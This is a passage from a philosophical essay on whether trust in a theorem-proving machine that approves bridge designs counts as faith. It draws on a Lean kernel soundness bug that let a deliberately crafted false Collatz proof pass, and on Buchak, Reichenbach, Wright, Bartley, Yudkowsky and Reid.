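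An incident in July 2026 showed the limits of both reasons. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, you always reach 1.) Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because it failed to check part of the definition of a type. The developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, adds that a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it too. That version did check the part that Lean missed, but it had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had just fixed. The disproof used an expression that exploited both bugs. Lean4Lean shared the bug in Lean's kernel because Carneiro had adapted that part of its code from Lean's.

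Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. After the Collatz episode, Lean (2026) advised anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update the independent checker nanoda as well as Lean, and promised to invest in more such checkers. The choice of checker matters, since nanoda rejected the false proofs that exploited one of the bugs Lean's developers fixed in September but accepted a false proof that exploited another.

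Harrison's argument from coincidence is strong when nobody is looking for a proof that exploits a bug, but weak when a person or program searches for one that both checkers will accept, because that search targets the rare cases in which both fail. M is somewhere in between. It doesn't search for bugs, but it tries every string of symbols, so it will eventually reach any string that exploits a bug in its check. The string might be so long that M would take billions of years to reach it, but a guarantee about everything M will ever list has to cover it.

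### Does a justification need a certificate?

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* gives three ways to deal with doubts about a kernel: check the result with an independent program, prove the kernel correct in a further theory, or keep the kernel small enough for people to check. All three still require trust, since a proof about the kernel needs a checker too, but they can change what we have to trust. Before Harrison's work, HOL Light users had to hope that the code for renaming variables worked in every unusual case. Afterwards, they could trust a proof that covered all these cases, though they also had to trust that Harrison's model matched the code. This is a smaller and more specific thing to trust, and others can examine it.

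Harrison also describes what he calls the "robust view", that bugs in proof assistants occur but rarely produce apparent proofs of real results, and that errors in describing the problem are more likely. The Collatz disproof is an exception, but it was produced deliberately. If the firm uses M to design bridges, a wrong figure for the steel is probably a greater danger than a bug in M's kernel.

To conclude from the five premises that an outside proof can't justify trust in M, we also have to assume that a proof justifies its conclusion only if we have already justified our trust in the system, the checker and ourselves. Lewis Carroll showed the problem with this kind of demand in an 1895 dialogue. A tortoise accepts A and "if A, then Z", but refuses to accept Z until Achilles adds the premise that if both are true, then Z is true. When Achilles adds it, the tortoise asks for another premise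 linking all three to Z, and so on forever. At some point we have to use a rule without first adding a premise that it is correct. If we always had to justify our trust in the source of a justification first, we couldn't justify even the claim that 7 × 8 = 56.

A proof may justify its conclusion if the method is in fact reliable and we have no particular reason to doubt it. On this view, a proof in Gentzen's system or in HOL4 can do so even though nobody has proved everything it depends on. But having no reason to doubt a method doesn't protect us from error. Readers of Quine's 1940 book had no particular reason to doubt his system until Rosser found the contradiction. We also can't ignore a reason for doubt once we have one. After Lean's developers announced the bug in July 2026, anyone relying on a proof from an untrusted source had a reason to check it again with the corrected kernel.

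Outside proofs are most useful for specific doubts. Gentzen's proof can help someone worried about induction for complex formulas, and Harrison's can help someone worried about renamed variables. Harrison concedes that he has no fully satisfactory answer for a sceptic who doubts the programming language, compiler, operating system or hardware.

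## Is the trust that remains a kind of faith?

Even with Gentzen's proof, a second checker and a good record, the firm relies on something that nobody has justified, at least the logic it uses to weigh this evidence. Some people would call that faith, but whether it is depends on what they mean by the word.

### What would count as faith

The philosopher Walter Kaufmann defined faith roughly as belief without much evidence. *Tania Lombrozo part 2* (2013), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, contrasts this with confidence based on evidence. Someone who "has faith" that her car will start usually has evidence from hundreds of other mornings.

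The firm's trust in PA is confidence of this kind, since mathematicians have used PA's axioms for more than a century without finding a contradiction. M has no such evidence. If its designers add the consistency of PA as an axiom, M has nothing to support it with, but it has nothing to support its axioms about addition either. By Kaufmann's definition, then, all its axioms are articles of faith, if M believes them at all. A person could reply that she sees the axioms are true because she understands what numbers are. It is hard to say what could support the axioms for M in the same way.

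Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, gives a definition that depends less on how much evidence one has than on whether one waits for more. She imagines a man who finds an envelope with evidence about whether his wife is cheating on him. If he has faith in her, he leaves it closed, even if he knows that he can't be certain. In general, a person has faith that X, expressed by some act, if:

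- she performs the act;
- the act is a risk on X, meaning that she prefers it to some alternative if X is true, but prefers the alternative if X is false;
- she would rather commit to the act now than look at more evidence about X before deciding.

Two people with the same evidence can therefore do the same thing, one with faith and one without. Suppose Ann and Erin are both 90% sure that Dan will keep a secret. Ann tells him her secret right away, while Erin asks someone else about Dan before telling him hers, so only Ann acts on faith. Similarly, if one firm builds to M's design at once and another waits for a second program to check the proof, only the first has faith in M.

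Faith of this kind can be rational. In one of Buchak's examples, an act is worth 10 if X is true and 0 if it is false, while the alternative is worth 1 either way. Suppose the act is building the bridge, and the firm is 95% sure that the design is safe. Building at once has an expected value of 9.5. If the firm first runs a conclusive test and builds only if the design passes, the expected value is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1, or 9.55. The test is worth 0.05, so the firm should skip it if it costs more. A test that could never lower the firm's credence below 10% would be worth nothing, because the firm would build whatever the result.

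A real firm would consider a collapse much worse than no bridge. If a collapse counts as −1,000, the same test is worth about 1 even when the firm is 99.9% sure. Buchak similarly observes that someone may have faith that her car will start when she needs to get to work, but not when she needs to take an organ to a hospital for a transplant.

Suppose M has credence 0.99 in its copy's verdicts and builds without asking for the proofs because it would rather build now than check them. By Buchak's definition, M has faith in the copy, but it wouldn't if it read every line of the proofs first. If the consistency of PA is one of M's axioms, M is certain of it and sees no risk, although its designers took that risk when they chose the axiom. M therefore doesn't have faith in the consistency of PA.

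Buchak rejects the idea that faith means being more confident than the evidence warrants. Such a person would have to think something like "this is 70% likely, but I am 90% sure of it", and she doubts that people can reliably do this. She also rejects the idea that faithful people act as if they were certain, since they would then bet a million dollars to win a penny. In a letter published in *Lara Buchak replies* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013), she calls it wrong and harmful to say that one needs no evidence because one has faith. For her, rational faith requires a high enough credence based on the evidence. So M's trust could be faith in her sense and still be well founded.

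Karl Popper used the word "faith" more broadly. In 1945 he discussed people who refuse to accept anything they can't defend by argument or experience. They can't defend this principle in that way, so by their own standard they should give it up. Popper concluded that arguments persuade only those who have already decided to listen to arguments, and he called this decision "an irrational faith in reason". *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined* (Cíntora, 2024) describes a dogma in this sense as anything one accepts with no justification or only a circular one. M's trust in its rules would count, because any argument M gave for them would use them. But everyone's trust in logic would count too, so the word would no longer distinguish M from an astrologer.

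### Reichenbach's wager

Hans Reichenbach tried to show in the 1930s that we can use induction without believing that it will work. His rule is to expect the proportion observed so far to continue. If it has rained on 40% of days, someone following the rule expects rain on about 40% of days in the long run.

| | The proportion of rainy days approaches a limit | It never approaches a limit |
|---|---|---|
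| Use induction | The estimates eventually stay as close to the limit as we like | There is no limit to find |
| Use another method | The method may or may not find the limit | There is no limit to find |

Induction does at least as well as any other method in both columns. If a fortune-teller's forecasts kept coming true, someone using induction would notice and start to rely on them. Reichenbach compared us to a blind man lost in the mountains who feels a path with his stick. He doesn't know where the path goes, but following it is his only chance of getting out. He can follow it without believing that it leads out, so he doesn't need faith in Kaufmann's sense.

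Many other rules have the same guarantee, which weakens this argument. For example, we could predict rain on 90% of days for the next million years and use induction after that. Reichenbach knew that he couldn't exclude such rules by their long-run results. He preferred induction because it is simpler, but its simplicity is no reason to expect it to succeed sooner.

The wager doesn't carry over to M, because PA doesn't find every truth that other methods find. Goodstein's theorem has a proof that goes beyond PA, and M will never list it if PA is consistent. The firm's other options also don't all fail when M's does:

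| | PA is sound | PA is not sound |
|---|---|---|
| Build to M's designs | M's mathematics is right | Some bridges may be unsafe |
| Use a weaker system, such as PRA | The mathematics is right, but fewer designs get approval | The mathematics may still be right |
| Build nothing | No bridges | No bridges and no collapses |

If PA isn't sound, the firm may be better off with PRA or with no bridges at all. It therefore has to judge how likely PA is to be sound, a judgment Reichenbach wanted to avoid. The market in theorems comes closer to his idea, because no efficient trader can keep beating it, but its guarantees depend on the assumption that the theorem prover is consistent. Reichenbach's argument also uses deduction to show that induction can't do worse, so it can't be our reason for trusting deduction.

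### Entitlement to what an inquiry presupposes

In a 2004 paper, Crispin Wright argued that some trust is rational without any evidence. Every inquiry has presuppositions, and if we doubted one, we would have to doubt that the inquiry was worth carrying out. For example, a chemist who weighs a sample presupposes that her senses are working. She could test them, but the test would have presuppositions of its own. Wright held that we are entitled to trust a presupposition if we have no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

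Critics such as Carrie Jenkins reply that this gives us a practical reason to accept the presupposition, not a reason to think it is true. A prize for trusting your senses would give you a reason to trust them, but it would not be evidence that they work. Wright can answer that the benefit in his case is knowledge, which is what an inquirer wants. But a claim is not more likely to be true because accepting it would let us learn many others.

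Such an entitlement may also cover only part of M's system. If it covered whatever any inquiry presupposes, it would cover the reliability of a crystal ball, which fortune-telling presupposes. The obvious remedy is to limit it to what every inquiry needs. That probably includes some basic logic, such as inferring χ from φ and φ → χ. It doesn't include all of PA's induction axioms, because the finitist does mathematics without most of them. The firm would still need a reason to trust the axioms left out. Gentzen's proof might provide one, if the firm finds its premises more secure than PA.

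### Holding everything open to criticism

Popper's student William Bartley thought that admitting an irrational faith in reason conceded too much. If everyone has to start from some commitment without a reason, a believer in any religion or ideology can claim the same right and refuse to hear objections. Bartley called this the *tu quoque* ("you too") argument. Yudkowsky remarks in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* that people who use it usually praise faith, yet say "science is based on faith too" as if it were an accusation.

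Antoni Diller argues in *Pancritical rationalism* that Bartley misread Popper as choosing reason for no reason. Popper did give a moral reason, that people who put emotion above argument end up settling disputes by force. That is a good reason to argue instead of fighting, but it doesn't show that arguments lead to the truth.

Bartley's own solution, published in 1962, was to give up the demand for justification. A rational person holds every position open to criticism, including this one, and keeps the positions that have survived criticism so far. Rationality then depends on how someone holds a belief. Trust in reason isn't faith, because the rationalist is willing to hear objections to it and doesn't claim to have justified it.

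This led to a paradox, which Bartley himself set out. Let A be "all positions are open to criticism", and let B be "A is open to criticism". A implies B, so if someone shows that B is false, A is false too. But then A was open to criticism, so B is true. It seems, then, that nobody can criticise B, which would make A false. Taliga (2022), whose argument Cíntora reports, replies that to criticise a claim is only to argue that it is false, and such an argument can fail. B can therefore be open to criticism even if every criticism of it fails.

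John Watkins, who asked in *Comprehensively Critical Rationalism* (1969) whether one can hold rationalism rationally, complained that no criticism could count against Bartley's view. If nobody finds a good criticism, the view stands, and if somebody does, that shows the view is open to criticism, as Bartley said. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* answers that a good criticism would still show that the view is wrong. Being open to criticism, as Bartley's standard requires, is necessary for being rational, but it is no reason to keep a view that has been refuted.

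Cíntora's objection is harder to answer. Any criticism uses some logic, such as the principle that a contradiction can't be true. We can question that principle, but we can't successfully argue against it without using it. So it is open to criticism but not to revision, which makes it look a lot like a dogma. The objection applies only to the part of logic that every criticism needs, because people can revise other parts, as intuitionists do when they give up the law of excluded middle.

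Taliga's version also makes it easy to count as rational. He considers a claim open to criticism if we can work out its consequences and compare them with our values. Cíntora imagines a creationist who makes this comparison but values agreement with Genesis above everything else, and invents a new excuse for each piece of contrary evidence. The creationist has listened to every criticism and answered it by his own standards, so Taliga seems unable to call him irrational.

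Agassi, another student of Popper's, thinks we should lower the standard of rationality from proof to openness to criticism, since nobody can meet the standard of proof. He prefers this to Bertrand Russell's suggestion that we adopt a principle of induction on faith. He also thinks improving reason matters more than defending it, and that we can use our existing methods to develop better ones.

M can't do this, because it has no way to drop an axiom, even after deriving a contradiction. By Bartley's standard M is completely dogmatic, unless we say that only something with beliefs can be dogmatic. The firm can meet the standard, because it can listen to a critic of PA and switch M off.

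### Examining a mind with itself

Yudkowsky also refuses to exempt anything from questioning, but he still demands justification. If someone asks why he expects the future to resemble the past, he answers that this expectation has worked before, that it would work in a simple universe, and that natural selection would have eliminated brains that did the opposite. Each part of the answer relies on the habit it is meant to support. He accepts this circularity because he can only examine his mind with the mind he has now. He distinguishes this from declaring that one must accept an assumption without examining it further.

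Yudkowsky distinguishes this circle from worse ones by imagining a sheet of paper with two sentences, "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams". The sheet supports itself, but nothing about how it was written connects it with helium. If such sheets were reliable, people could learn physics without observing the world. Believers who trust the Bible because it says it is true make a similar mistake. He adds that he would take the Bible's claim to be true more seriously if it had been right about everything else, such as by including the periodic table centuries before chemists discovered it.

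The main difficulty, which Yudkowsky's own examples raise, is that bad reasoning can support itself as well as ours does. He describes beings who expect that whatever has happened often is less likely to happen again. This habit has always failed them, and when someone asks why they keep it, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" Yudkowsky answers that evolution wouldn't have produced minds like that, but the beings wouldn't accept his evidence for evolution, because it too relies on the past. He admits that no argument could persuade a listener who doesn't already reason in roughly the right way.

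Alston faced the same problem with a crystal ball that is used to confirm its own reliability. Yudkowsky's examination can still be useful to someone who reasons roughly as we do, because it can give an unfavorable result. He points out that people usually lose their religion while they are still religious, for example when they notice that nobody answers their prayers. Similarly, a person who checks her own memory may find it worse than she thought.

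### Using a rule without believing in it

Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* ends some months after it begins, with the tortoise still asking for more premises. Achilles has nearly filled his notebook with a thousand and one steps, and the tortoise expects several million more.

The tortoise lacks a habit of drawing conclusions, and no premise can supply it. M has something like this habit in its program. When φ and φ → χ are both on its list, M prints χ. This instruction isn't one of the sentences on the list. M can follow it without listing "my rules are reliable", and if M didn't follow it, adding that sentence to the list wouldn't make M print anything.

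So M can reason without any belief that goes beyond its evidence, because it doesn't need a belief about its rules. This removes only one reason for calling M's trust faith. Engineers could program a machine to print φ whenever φ → χ and χ are on its list. That rule is a fallacy, but the machine would follow it as M follows its own rules, without any belief about it. We can't learn from Carroll's dialogue which rules we may use without first defending them.

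The difference between using and believing also helps with the dispute in the comments on *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* about whether a machine that keeps its deduction engine already trusts it. Suppose the machine knows which two boxes it will have to choose between. It can deduce that box B is deadly, that the engine would choose box A, and that a random guess would choose B half the time. It has then used the engine to find a reason to keep it, without making any general claim about the engine, so in this case the reader who saw no need for a further belief is right.

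If the machine doesn't yet know what will be in the boxes, it is in the same position as M with its copy's verdicts, and Christiano is right that it needs the general claim that the engine is right. The machine relies on the engine in both cases, but only in this one does it also need a belief about the engine. People use the word "trust" for both the reliance and the belief.

Another commenter argued that guessing is at least as bad as using the engine, because the machine can prove that the random guesser produces falsehoods but can't prove this about the engine. This argument resembles Reichenbach's wager. The reply was that correct deductions take energy, which the machine would do better to save if they don't help. It therefore needs some estimate of how useful the engine is, which it could get from a credence in the engine's conclusions, as in the bets on M's theorems.

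### Those who accept the word

Some writers call this trust faith. Willard used the word for the axiom by which his systems assume their own consistency. Marchal uses it for the decision to let a doctor replace one's brain with a digital copy. The doctor has to bet on how detailed the copy must be, and Marchal argues that no experiment could prove the bet right. In one of his examples, a machine scans a man in Brussels and builds a copy of him in Amsterdam, leaving the original unchanged. Before the scan, the man is certain he will find himself in Brussels. The man who wakes up in Amsterdam sees that he was wrong, but he will never convince the one in Brussels. The example is about survival rather than proof, but M also has to rely on a description when it approves a successor.

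Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that everyone has to trust their natural faculties. He criticised sceptics who accepted reason but doubted the senses. He wrote that both came out of the same shop, so if one is faulty, the other may be too. He also thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, and he saw the same fault in any argument that our faculties are reliable. He concluded that we must rely on them until God gives us new ones to judge the old ones with.

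Richard Foley defended a similar view in a 2001 book on intellectual trust. For much the same reason as Reid, he held that every inquiry requires a leap of faith in ourselves. He thought this trust should have limits, because we can lose it when our opinions conflict with one another or with good evidence about our mistakes. He also argued that if I trust my own faculties, I have some reason to trust other people, whose faculties are much like mine. By this argument M would have a reason to trust its copy, but Löb's theorem still prevents M from turning that reason into a proof.

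Reid and Foley hold that everyone needs some basic trust in perception, memory and reasoning. The believer needs it too, since he has to read his scripture and remember what it says, and his trust in the scripture is an addition to it. So neither view lets him defend just any doctrine with the *tu quoque*.

### The believer in a false oracle

Imagine a man who believes whatever a certain box prints. The box prints claims about bridges, and also the claim that everything it prints is true. Some of the bridge claims are false, but they never contradict each other or anything else he believes.

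The box's approval of itself gives it no advantage over M. If the box listed all the theorems of a consistent system as strong as PA, that system couldn't prove its own consistency. We also learn little from the man's lack of doubt. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls someone an anti-expert about a claim if she believes it and it is false, or doesn't believe it and it is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a consistent person who knows what she believes can't think that she is an anti-expert. If she knows that she believes a bridge is safe, then being an anti-expert about that claim would mean that the bridge isn't safe, which contradicts her belief.

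The same is true of milder doubts. Someone who is more than 99% sure that the bridge is safe, and knows that she is this sure, can't coherently think there is a 5% chance that she is this sure and wrong. So the man with the box will approve of his present opinions as long as he is coherent and knows what they are, however bad the box is.

If M's axioms are true, M is better off than the man. Reliabilists would say that this is enough, but neither M nor the man can establish it by examining their own reasoning. The firm has more evidence if it checks M's work. It can repeat M's calculations, run another program and stop using M if something goes wrong. The man could do the same with his box, but if he decides that the box is right whenever it disagrees with a calculation, he rules out the only tests that could show it is wrong.

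Such tests aren't enough to catch some errors. Suppose the swaying of bridge 12 never drops below the threshold, but PA can't prove this. Engineers could give a machine all of M's axioms and one more, "the swaying of bridge 12 drops below the threshold at some step". This machine is consistent if PA is, and, as we saw earlier, no calculation can refute a false claim of this form. Like M, it would detect no fault in itself. The firm can still prefer M, because people who understand what whole numbers are have a reason to accept PA's axioms, while nobody has a reason to accept the one about bridge 12. Neither machine has that reason, since each treats all its axioms alike.
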